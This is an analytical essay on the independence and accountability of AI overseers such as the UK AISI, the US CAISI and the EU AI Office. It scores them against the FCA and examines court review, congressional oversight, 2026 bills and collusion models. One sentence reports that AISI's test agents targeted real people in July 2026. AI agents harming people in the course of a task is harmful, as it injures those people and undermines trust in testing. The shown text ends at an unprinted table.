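The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveys regulators in energy, electronic communications, rail, air transport and water. The latest round covered 149 regulators in 42 countries, according to Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*. The survey scores independence, accountability and scope of action separately, so having many powers doesn't raise a regulator's independence score. The independence questions cover relations with the executive, staff and budget, and some are meant to capture practice as well as law, according to the OECD's *Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*.

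The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* scores regulators' independence from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more independence. The average in OECD countries rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. Air transport regulators had the lowest average, at 3.70, and water regulators the highest, at 4.39. Governments evidently did little in those five years to strengthen existing regulators' legal protection. The survey covers regulators in five sectors but no AI overseers, and it excludes the United States.

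### Do independent agencies on paper act independently?

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared formal with de facto independence in 16 Western European agencies. It measured de facto independence using signs such as how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency met with politicians or industry, who influenced its budget, and whether its appointments were partisan.

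Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which lets an agency belong partly to a group, say to a degree of 0.7, instead of being simply in or out. This let him compare each agency's degree of independence on paper with its degree of independence in practice. He concluded that formal independence was not necessary for independence in practice, because some agencies were more independent in practice than on paper, and not sufficient, because others were less so.

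Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, name some of them. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than their laws suggested. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice. Across all 16 agencies, the line that best fitted the scores was:

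de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The estimated slope is 0.37, so an agency with 0.2 more formal independence would be expected to have only about 0.07 more in practice. Formal independence explained just 5% of the variation in practical independence. But the slope has a standard error of 0.43, so its true value could be zero or above 1. The results from these sixteen agencies show that a good law does not guarantee independence, but the sample is far too small to show that the law makes no difference.

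Maggetti found that agencies tended to be more independent from politicians if they were older, or if they were in countries where several parties or institutions must agree before policy can change. This suggests that AISI will be less independent from ministers, since it is three years old and the Prime Minister can reorganise it with an announcement. Maggetti also found that agencies that took an active part in European networks tended to be more independent from industry. AISI belongs to an international network, which may help it in the same way.

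*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a larger study, found a stronger link between agencies' legal independence and their independence in practice. It used the dates of office of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European agencies to measure political control in two ways. The first was how often a chief executive left within six months of a change of government. After Greece's 2004 election, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. The second was turnover, calculated as 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive stayed.

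After adjusting for differences between countries, Hanretty and Koop found that formally independent agencies did modestly better on these measures. The strength of the rule of law had about twice as large an effect. The result is rather fragile. The correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03 without those adjustments, and the effect lost statistical significance when they extended the six-month window to nine or 12 months. Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, because an obedient chief executive may stay for decades.

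Turnover, at least, is easy to calculate for an AI overseer. The average rate in the study was 0.19, or a stay of about five years, and the highest was 0.73. CAISI's two permanent directors in 2026 stayed for about a week and about three months, which gives a rate of roughly 7. Using a single bad year exaggerates the problem, but the job would look insecure under any choice of weights.

### Does accountability reduce independence?

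Gilardi's index treats accountability as a loss of independence. On its question about an agency's obligations to parliament, an agency with none scores 1, one that sends an annual report for information scores 0.67, and one that is fully accountable scores 0. Anyone who used the index to test whether independence and accountability conflict would find that they do, because Gilardi built the conflict into the scoring.

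In Hanretty and Koop's survey of 175 agencies, those with greater duties to report to the legislature tended to have more formal independence. This is probably because legislators want to hear directly from an agency when no minister controls it. The survey shows that lawmakers often combine independence with reporting duties, though it doesn't prove that reporting is harmless.

It is less clear whether accountability improves an agency's work. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) examined competition authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014, using quality ratings based partly on expert opinion. Authorities with more formal independence did better work, but those with more formal accountability to politicians did not. The study counted only duties to inform and explain, whereas Bovens also requires possible consequences,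 so stronger accountability might have more effect. The main reason to want accountability, however, is to prevent abuse of power, which a measure of average quality can miss. An authority could decide 99 cases well and still use one more to punish a company that had annoyed its chairman.

A better measure would therefore score accountability separately, both in law and in practice. Maman, Jordana and colleagues offer a tool that does this in *Measuring the democratic qualities of regulatory bodies*. It also scores transparency, participation and inclusiveness.

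### Scoring four overseers

The table compares three AI overseers with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has regulated British financial firms under a statute since 2013. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another scorer could reasonably score several features differently. The first four features follow Gilardi's scale.

| Feature | FCA | EU AI Office | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
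| Head has a long fixed term | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Law protects the head from dismissal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Budget comes from fees, not government | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive can't overturn its decisions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the legislature can abolish it | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| It has no duty to promote the industry | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| It can compel firms to give information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
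| It can fine firms or restrict products | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **6.77** | **2.83** | **0.83** | **0.33** |
| **Average (sum ÷ 8)** | **0.85** | **0.35** | **0.10** | **0.04** |

The FCA's chief executive has a five-year term, and the Treasury can remove him only on grounds such as incapacity, serious misconduct or a conflict of interest. The FCA gets half a point on promotion because since 2023 it has had a secondary duty to support the industry's competitiveness and growth. AISI also gets half a point on promotion because its own job is to test models, but its minister leads the drive to use more AI. The AI Office gets half a point for its legal basis because the Commission created it by decision, but the AI Act gives it tasks that only legislators can take away.

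No law specifically protects the heads of the three AI overseers from dismissal, and Gilardi's scale gives 0.33 in such cases. CAISI therefore scores 0.33 for its head's job security, even though the administration removed Collin Burns from that post within days.

With equal weights, the AI Office ranks a clear second, but most of its score comes from its powers. Hanretty and Koop would say that powers have nothing to do with independence. The next table excludes them, then applies two other sets of weights to the remaining six features.

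| Weights | FCA | EU AI Office | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight features equal | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Powers left out, other six equal | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Powers left out, promotion counts double | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Powers left out, legal basis counts double | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Without its powers, the AI Office has a sum of 0.83, the same as AISI. Doubling the weight of the promotion feature raises AISI's sum to 1.33 and the total weight to 7, so AISI scores 1.33 ÷ 7 = 0.19 and overtakes the AI Office. Doubling the weight of the legal basis reverses the order. Second place therefore depends on the choice of weights, while first and last place are fairly safe because the FCA stays first and CAISSI last throughout.

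An accountability score could give a body up to one point each for reporting to the legislature, giving firms its reasons before acting against them, and being subject to an independent court or tribunal that can reverse its decisions. The FCA would score 3 out of 3. The AI Office would score about 2.5, because the Commission reports to the European Parliament on its behalf. AISI and CAISSI would score about 0.5 each, because others answer to legislators for them and they make no binding decisions that a court could reverse. The AI Office is thus almost as accountable as the FCA by this measure but much less independent, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

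### What the scores miss

An index of legal rules doesn't measure whether a developer will give a testing institute access to its next model, or whether the White House will object. AISI's score would have been the same the day before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without it and the day after. The feature on compulsory information comes closest to measuring this access, but even a legal power to demand information may achieve little if a company answers slowly and sends the least useful documents.

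Informal instructions, like those that CAISSI's staff reportedly received, don't affect the score either. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) warns that undue pressure can come at many points in an agency's life, and that formal safeguards work only if they influence the daily habits of leaders and staff. It also treats how an agency attracts and keeps staff as crucial to its independence. That would count against CAISSI, which has been losing staff.

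Secrecy makes the scoring unreliable. Nobody outside government can score a framework that the government won't release. Gilardi also relied on questionnaires that the agencies' own officials filled in, as did Hanretty and Koop. Hanretty and Koop checked the answers of 20 competition authorities against the statutes and found high agreement, but they could do so because the statutes were public.

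An overseer can also be very independent but have no decisions to make. METR, the non-profit auditor, has its own board, and no minister can dismiss its head. It would do well on most questions about political independence, but it has no power to delay a model. Independence also doesn't guarantee that a body with many decisions to make will do good work. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, was independent on paper and in practice and had more than 2,500 employees, as Gilardi and Maggetti point out, but it failed to prevent the financial crisis and the government broke it up.

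### Measuring what overseers do

Counting what an overseer does would fill some of these gaps. For example, CAISI's known public reports amount to less than a quarter of the evaluations it had completed by May 2026. This figure is crude because some of the evaluated models were unreleased. A fairer measure would count only models released at least, say, six months earlier.

| Measure | What a bad result might mean | How an overseer or developer could game it |
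|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations published within six months of a model's release | Ministers or developers are blocking reports | Publish many short, empty reports |
| Share of serious findings that led to a repair, delay or restriction | Developers ignore the overseer | Report only faults that are easy to fix |
| Share of frontier models tested before release, and days of access | The overseer depends on developers' goodwill | Give early access to a weaker version |
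| Share of draft findings changed after comments from ministers or developers | Outsiders are softening reports | Make the request by phone |
| Share of senior staff who join a developer within two years of leaving | Staff may be going easy on future employers | Hire them through a consultancy |

The second measure is a percentage, so it needs the raw numbers beside it. Suppose a strict tester reports ten serious faults and developers repair eight, while a timid tester reports two minor ones and developers repair both. The timid tester scores 100% and the strict one 80%, although the strict tester has made the public much safer. Someone would also have to decide before the test what counts as serious, or a tester could reclassify as not serious every fault that a developer refused to fix.

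Small numbers are another difficulty. If only eight frontier models come out in a year, a single refusal lowers AISI's share of models tested by 12.5 percentage points. A list of the tested models would be more informative than the percentage, because readers could see that the missing one was Mythos 5.1 and ask why.

Researchers can already gather some of the evidence without new reporting. They can compare the dates when overseers' heads leave with the dates of elections, as Hanretty and Koop did, and record how long an overseer takes to answer a parliamentary committee. AISI took almost two months to answer Liam Byrne's request to meet. For measures that depend on confidential files, such as changes to draft findings, a national audit office would be a better source than the overseer, which has an obvious interest in the score.

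## Can courts and legislatures correct an AI overseer?

A low score for independence or accountability leads to correction only if someone can act on it. A court can overturn an overseer's decision, and a legislature can question the overseer, rewrite its powers or cut its budget. In 2026, American courts had few formal decisions about AI models to review, and Congress got few answers to its questions.

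### What a challenger needs

Anyone who wants a court to correct an overseer needs a decision that judges can review, standing to challenge it, access to the evidence behind it and a remedy that arrives in time.

American judges usually review only "final" agency action. Under a 1997 Supreme Court test, the agency must have finished deliberating, and its decision must have legal consequences. A ban on selling a model would qualify, but a CAISI report that a model is easy to misuse probably would not. Even if the developer lost half its customers because of the report, no one's legal rights would have changed.

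To have standing, a challenger must show an injury that the overseer caused and the court can relieve. Secrecy can make this impossible. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who sued could not show that the agency would intercept their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden leaked a secret order from a different programme, under which the NSA collected the phone records of Verizon customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful. A security company that never gets early access to a covered frontier model has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether officials rejected it as a trusted partner or the developer never proposed it.

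Judges also need to see why officials acted. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because internal documents showed that the department's stated reason was "contrived". Such documents might matter in a case about an AI model too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the June export controls on Anthropic as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect. If that is right, a court that saw only the test results would learn little about the real reasons for the controls.

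Courts are much better at correcting an overseer that is too strict than one that is too lenient. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against death row prisoners who wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. It held that judges should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer can challenge a ban in court, but a hospital that fears being attacked with a dangerous model usually can't force a regulator to ban the model.

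### Requests that leave nothing to review

When a developer limits a launch because officials asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the decision is legally the developer's own. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model, and how they record such demands. The senators asked specifically about cases where officials raise the prospect of export controls if the developer refuses.

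Courts don't always accept an agency's claim that it hasn't made a decision they can review. In 2012 the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an environmental agency's order to restore their land before the agency had gone to court to enforce it. The Court considered the order's consequences serious enough to allow the challenge because the couple risked large daily fines while they waited.

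An informal threat is harder to challenge. In 2024 the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that Maria Vullo, a New York regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the association. It alleged that Vullo had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer cooperated. But in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. So the victim of even a well-documented threat may get no compensation.

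Congress could give developers a right to ask officials to put any such request in writing, as a formal order with reasons, and to ignore the request if officials refuse. A developer that feared the White House might never use this right, but it would at least help one that was willing to sue and had no formal decision to challenge.

### Who interprets the law after *Loper Bright*?

Until 2024, American judges usually accepted a regulator's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

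Suppose Congress let a regulator restrict models that pose "a serious risk to public safety", and the regulator applied this to a model that gives bad advice about pensions. Before 2024, the regulator would have needed only a reasonable interpretation of the phrase to win in court, but now it needs the best one. This is a useful check on mission creep, and it also limits how far a new President's appointees can change the regulator's powers by reinterpreting the statute, because a court's reading will bind them.

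*Loper Bright* gives judges more influence over a technical subject, but they don't have to settle every technical question. Congress can expressly let a regulator set a threshold, and judges will then mainly check that the regulator stayed within that authority and reasoned sensibly. Judges also tend to respect an agency's scientific findings, such as whether a model can write working exploit code. The ruling is of little help to a developer facing export controls, because Congress has exempted those controls from the ordinary review on which the ruling was based.

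### The President can dismiss the regulator

*Loper Bright* made American regulators less independent of judges, and a Supreme Court ruling on 29 June 2026 made many of them less independent of the President too. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, although the statute allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies had relied.

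The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that could fine developers or ban models would almost certainly use such powers, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but it did so because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would not have.

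Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts defending the ruling by saying that officials have to answer to the President so that the President can answer to the people. This is a serious argument, since nobody can vote out a commissioner, but an election is a poor remedy for most abuses by an AI regulator. Hardly any voter would choose a President because of an unfair three-week delay to one company's model, and a President in his last term doesn't face another election.

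Roberts also wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is already one. The GAO's head serves for 15 years, and the President can't dismiss him. Congress might place an AI testing institute in its own branch on the same model, so that it could publish results the White House disliked. But the institute could not ban anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It therefore seems that an American AI overseer can't have both power over developers and protection from the President.

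Congress could still make it harder for the President to direct a regulator. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of the regulator's members to be present for decisions, or a supermajority to approve them, so that one party's appointees could not act alone. These rules would work well against a President who wanted to punish a developer, but not against one who wanted no oversight, because he could dismiss enough members to stop the agency from acting.

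The Supreme Court left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials under an agency head from removal, which might matter for CAISSI's director. The question is theoretical so far because no statute protects the director.

### National security and the speed of courts

Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the government about national security. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video app, to sell it or see it banned in the United States. TikTok sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The judges gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with Americans' data. Judges would probably show similar caution if a developer disputed a warning about cyberattacks, particularly if the evidence were classified.

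The TikTok case took just over eight months, which is extremely fast for a case that reaches the Supreme Court. If developers replace their models about every 12 weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a banned model would be worth very little by the time its developer won in court.

A judge can suspend an order much sooner, but the developer must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The government can also withdraw the order before the judge rules and argue that there is nothing left to decide. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway, as in 2024, when the Supreme Court let a man continue challenging his past placement on the no-fly list because the government had not shown that it would never put him back. A late ruling won't restore lost sales, but it can limit what officials may do to other developers.

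### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature can review an agency's work without waiting for someone with standing to sue. In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of overseeing agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, for example by reading its files or holding regular hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, and step in when someone complains.

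McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, in which they look for problems themselves. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time reviewing decisions that bother nobody, whereas a complaint points them to a problem and lets them take credit for fixing it. So a Congress that holds few hearings may still be overseeing its agencies well.

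But people can raise an alarm only about what they can see. The review of covered frontier models is secret, so developers can't compare their treatment with a rival's, and officials who talk may lose their jobs. Congress found out that CAISI had stopped publishing through a leak to *The Wall Street Journal*. Leaks are an unreliable alarm because they depend on an official who is upset enough to talk and willing to risk being fired.

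Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators respond to complaints, also favours organised groups. A developer will complain about a strict test, but nobody may notice a lenient one until a model causes harm. Legislators therefore also need police-patrol oversight, in which they make routine checks themselves, at least for the secret parts of AI oversight.

### The tools of a legislature

A founding statute would make it easier to raise the alarm. If the law required CAISSI to publish a summary within 90 days of a model's release, anyone could see when one was missing. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that examines competition with China, could cite only the weaker wording of the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan had told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and publish the results "as appropriate", which lets officials publish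 nothing.

Congress also controls the budget, but a cut can easily punish the wrong office. CAISI did not choose to stop publishing, and its 2026 allocation was already tiny. Congress could instead bar the Commerce Department from spending money to block CAISI's reports, or withhold part of the National Cyber Director's budget until they are published.

Expiry dates force legislators to vote again, but they may not know what they are voting for. Before Snowden's leak, Congress several times renewed the part of the Patriot Act that the NSA was using to collect phone records in bulk, while few Americans knew about the collection. When that part of the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiring power over AI models should therefore come with a public account of how officials have used it, published well before the vote.

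The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could regularly audit a US agency that oversees AI. Its auditors can hold security clearances, and it can sue agencies that withhold records. But it can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Because the NSA runs the classified test for AI models, a President might try to use that exception to withhold records of the test. Britain's National Audit Office could examine how the AI Security Institute spends its money, but it may not question the merits of government policy.

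Congress's intelligence committees can see more, but they may be unable to use what they learn. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a secret briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter, he told the Vice President that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or outside experts. The public learned of the surveillance from a newspaper more than two years later. A committee that examines AI tests would need its own engineers with security clearances, and a procedure for publishing its conclusions even if the White House objects.

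### Questions without answers

Congress began asking about CAISI's missing reports in June 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter that officials let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", but he set no deadline (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the reports had helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August and gave them 30 days to reply. They asked who decides whether to restrict a model, on what criteria, and how a developer can submit evidence and appeal. They offered to accept a classified annex, so officials could reply without making classified information public. On 13 August Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why officials had blocked the reports, removed the centre's announcement of testing agreements and, as he put it, ousted both of its directors.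 He asked for an answer by 1 September.

No reply to either August letter has come to light. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about the industry's influence on the framework for reviewing models. That month Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained to the administration that the Commerce Department as a whole had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that CAISSI was still not publishing its research in November.

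Officials could ignore these letters partly because most came from the minority party, which normally can't issue subpoenas. The party will gain that power in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that several incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. Some of these chairs have also lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

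Subpoenas may not produce quick answers either. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer. The administration told him not to testify, the committee sued, and he appeared in June 2021, after a new President had taken office.

### The bills of 2026

Congress could require disclosure by law instead of requesting it in individual letters. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Developers would have to submit to private auditors overseen by the Commerce Department, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft would also have placed a three-year block on state laws on how companies develop AI models.

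The two authors then split the draft because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One part would give CAISI a statutory basis. Another, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules for developers.

| Proposal | Provisions on the overseers | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
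| Great American AI Act | Statute for CAISI, with $100 million a year for 2027–2029; Commerce Department oversees private auditors | Split into separate bills |
| CAISI bill | Statute for the centre, with $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Through the House Science Committee unanimously in June; no floor vote known |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent organisations review developers | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
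| Senate negotiations | Government auditors under the Commerce Secretary; federal courts hear challenges to a ban | No agreed bill |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | NIST writes standards; both government and independent experts test models | An outline, published on 7 October |

These proposals mostly set up oversight of developers and include few checks on the overseers. The Great American AI Act would give the GAO a role, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the GAO would study how well federal agencies adopt AI and which laws burden innovation. It would not check whether the testing centre treats developers fairly.

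The CAISI bill would at least stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre simply by announcing it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Either sum would only be an authorisation, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Roll Call mentions no fixed term for the director and no duty to publish test results, the two protections that would have mattered most in 2026.

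The Senate negotiators came closest to a check on the government. They discussed letting developers go to federal court if officials want to block an unsafe model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such a law would give developers a decision they could challenge before a judge, which Anthropic lacked in practice in June. But the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

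Obernolte had hoped for a House vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to start again. Trahan may pursue a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. It would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Trump has suggested that existing powers are enough, so he might veto the bill. If every member voted and all Democrats supported it, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

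### The cost of more review

Defenders of a strong overseer worry that courts and committees will slow it down in an emergency, when even a week of legal argument could lead to deaths. Litigation also favours rich companies. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can fight every order, partly to discourage the regulator from issuing more, while a company with 20 employees may give in to an order that is plainly wrong.

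American mining law offers a good model for reviewing an AI overseer's decisions. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the affected area immediately. The mine's operator has 30 days to challenge the order before a specialised commission, separate from the inspectors, but the order stays in force during the challenge. The miners' representatives can also apply to the commission, for example to restore an order that the inspectors have lifted. A similar rule for AI would let the people at risk challenge a lenient decision, which ordinary courts seldom allow. A court might take months over such a case, so an AI tribunal would need its own technical advisers and deadlines measured in days.

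Small developers would need help with legal costs. Federal law already lets some businesses recover their legal fees if they win and the government's position was not substantially justified. But to qualify, a business must be worth no more than $7 million and have no more than 500 employees, and many AI start-ups raise more than $7 million before they have a product. A higher limit would help, as would a short written procedure that companies could use without a large legal team. If the tribunal found a flaw in the test itself, the regulator should have to correct every order based on it, so that small companies could benefit from cases that larger ones paid for.

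## Can overseers check one another without an endless chain of overseers?

Courts and legislatures can correct an AI overseer, but they can also abuse their own power. If every overseer needs another overseer, no number of them seems enough.

### The regress

This worry is much older than AI. The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. About five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had found it absurd that a guardian of the city should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz noted that Juvenal's question suggests an infinite series of guards.

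Applied to AI overseers, the argument has four premises:

1. A body with power over others is safe only if a safe body checks it.
2. A body that can check another has power over it.
3. Checks run in one direction. If A checks B, then B can't check A, even through other bodies.
4. There are only so many bodies.

It follows that no overseer is safe. The chain must end with a body that nobody checks, and by premise 1 that body is unsafe. The body below it relies on an unsafe checker, so it is unsafe too, as is every body down to the first. Bendor and Swistak's *On Accountability and Hierarchy* makes a similar argument about bureaucracies, that a new agency supervising an incompetent one only moves the problem up a step. They argue that democratic controls are the only solution.

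In one of his several replies, Hurwicz rejected premise 1 because some people behave well even when nobody checks them. He called them "intervenors" if they also have the power to discourage misconduct by others, and he thought well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. But outsiders can't easily tell in advance which officials will behave well unchecked.

In his more useful reply, he rejects premise 3, that checks run in one direction. Suppose guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, the chain becomes a circle, and three guards are enough. Elections work in a similar way. The police watch the citizens, elected officials supervise the police, and the citizens can vote the officials out.

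Three guards watching one another in a circle may all stay honest, because each is watched by an honest guard, but the arrangement doesn't guarantee this. If all three are stealing, none of them has a reason to report the others. Hurwicz assumed that watching people makes them behave truthfully, which requires that the guards don't collude and that each can see what the next one does and get a thief punished.

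Before 2002, the large American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. No large firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report just after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had approved. The firms need not have agreed to go easy on one another, since each knew that a firm it criticised might soon review its own work.

Hurwicz described a case in which ambitious officials broke up collusion. Members of an agency took bribes and shared them with their supervisors, who in turn shared them with theirs. Judicial officials outside the agency then set up a sting operation, which led to arrests and advanced the judicial officials' careers. So a circle of AI overseers is more likely to work if some members gain from exposing the others.

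### How to stop a supervisor from hiding findings

A company can reward an official for staying silent without paying cash, for instance by not criticising the agency in public. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models such deals mathematically.

The model includes a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which sets the agency's pay. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't. A firm with cheap technology can therefore pretend that its costs are high and collect extra profit. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. It can then show Congress the evidence or claim to have found nothing, but it can't invent evidence.

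If the agency reports that the technology is cheap, the firm loses its extra profit, *R*, so it is willing to pay for silence. The agency will report honestly if

(1 + *λ*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ *R*

Here *s*₁ is the agency's income when it reports cheap technology, and *s*₀ is its income when it reports nothing. A bribe worth £1 to the agency costs the firm £(1 + *λ*), because secret favours are inefficient and risky. The left side is therefore what the firm would have to spend to replace the reward the agency loses by staying silent. If *R* is £10 million and *λ* is 1, a reward of £5 million is enough to keep the agency honest.

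Few governments would pay a testing institute a £5 million bonus for reporting bad news. They could instead make favours more expensive by punishing them, which raises *λ*, or reduce *R*, the firm's gain from secrecy. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should partly rely on reducing *R*, even though this weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs when Congress doesn't know the firm's technology.

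For an AI developer, *R* might be the money it saves when a tester keeps quiet about a dangerous model. A developer has a much stronger reason to want the tester to keep quiet if the finding would lead to a six-month ban that costs £500 million than if it would lead to a two-week repair that costs £20 million. Very harsh penalties can therefore make honest findings rarer, although very mild ones give developers less reason to build safe models.

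Laffont and Tirole avoid an endless chain of overseers in their model only by assuming that Congress serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. In June 2026, White House officials stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Giving CAISI a bonus for reporting honestly to those officials would not have made the findings public.

### Splitting the supervisor in two

Dividing supervision between two bodies can make bribery harder even if both are corruptible. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed this for regulators who each hold a different piece of information about the firm.

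Suppose overseer A has found a flaw in a model. The developer would gain £10 million from A's silence if overseer B has found nothing, but only £2 million if B has also found a flaw, because the model will then be late anyway. A single overseer doing both jobs would know which case it was in and could demand up to £10 million in the first. If the overseers are separate, A doesn't know what B has found. To be sure the developer will accept, A can't ask for more than £2 million, so the government can keep A honest with a smaller reward.

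Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only such safe offers. A bolder overseer might ask for £10 million and risk a refusal. A and B also have to keep their findings from each other until they report, though testers who pool their information may understand a model better.

The two bodies can also work at different times. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one agency that inspects a firm both before and after accidents with two agencies that divide these tasks. A firm that deals with a single agency over a long period can spread its favours over many occasions, which makes them easier to arrange. With separate agencies, an inspector who takes a bribe risks the accident investigator discovering both the firm's negligence and the bribe.

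In Canada, for example, the Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and investigated crashes. The government eventually gave accident investigation to an independent board. Britain has no such board for AI. When AISI's test agents targeted real people in July 2026, AISI investigated the incident and chose METR as the outside reviewer.

### Two overseers, two kinds of error

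Honest overseers make mistakes too. Suppose each of two overseers misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if they use similar tests, they will tend to miss the same models. When both have the same error rate *p*, the probability that both err is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for no correlation to 1 if they always err together. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the model with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, three times as often as independent overseers.

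Overseers can also block safe models by mistake. The table assumes that each does so with probability 0.1.

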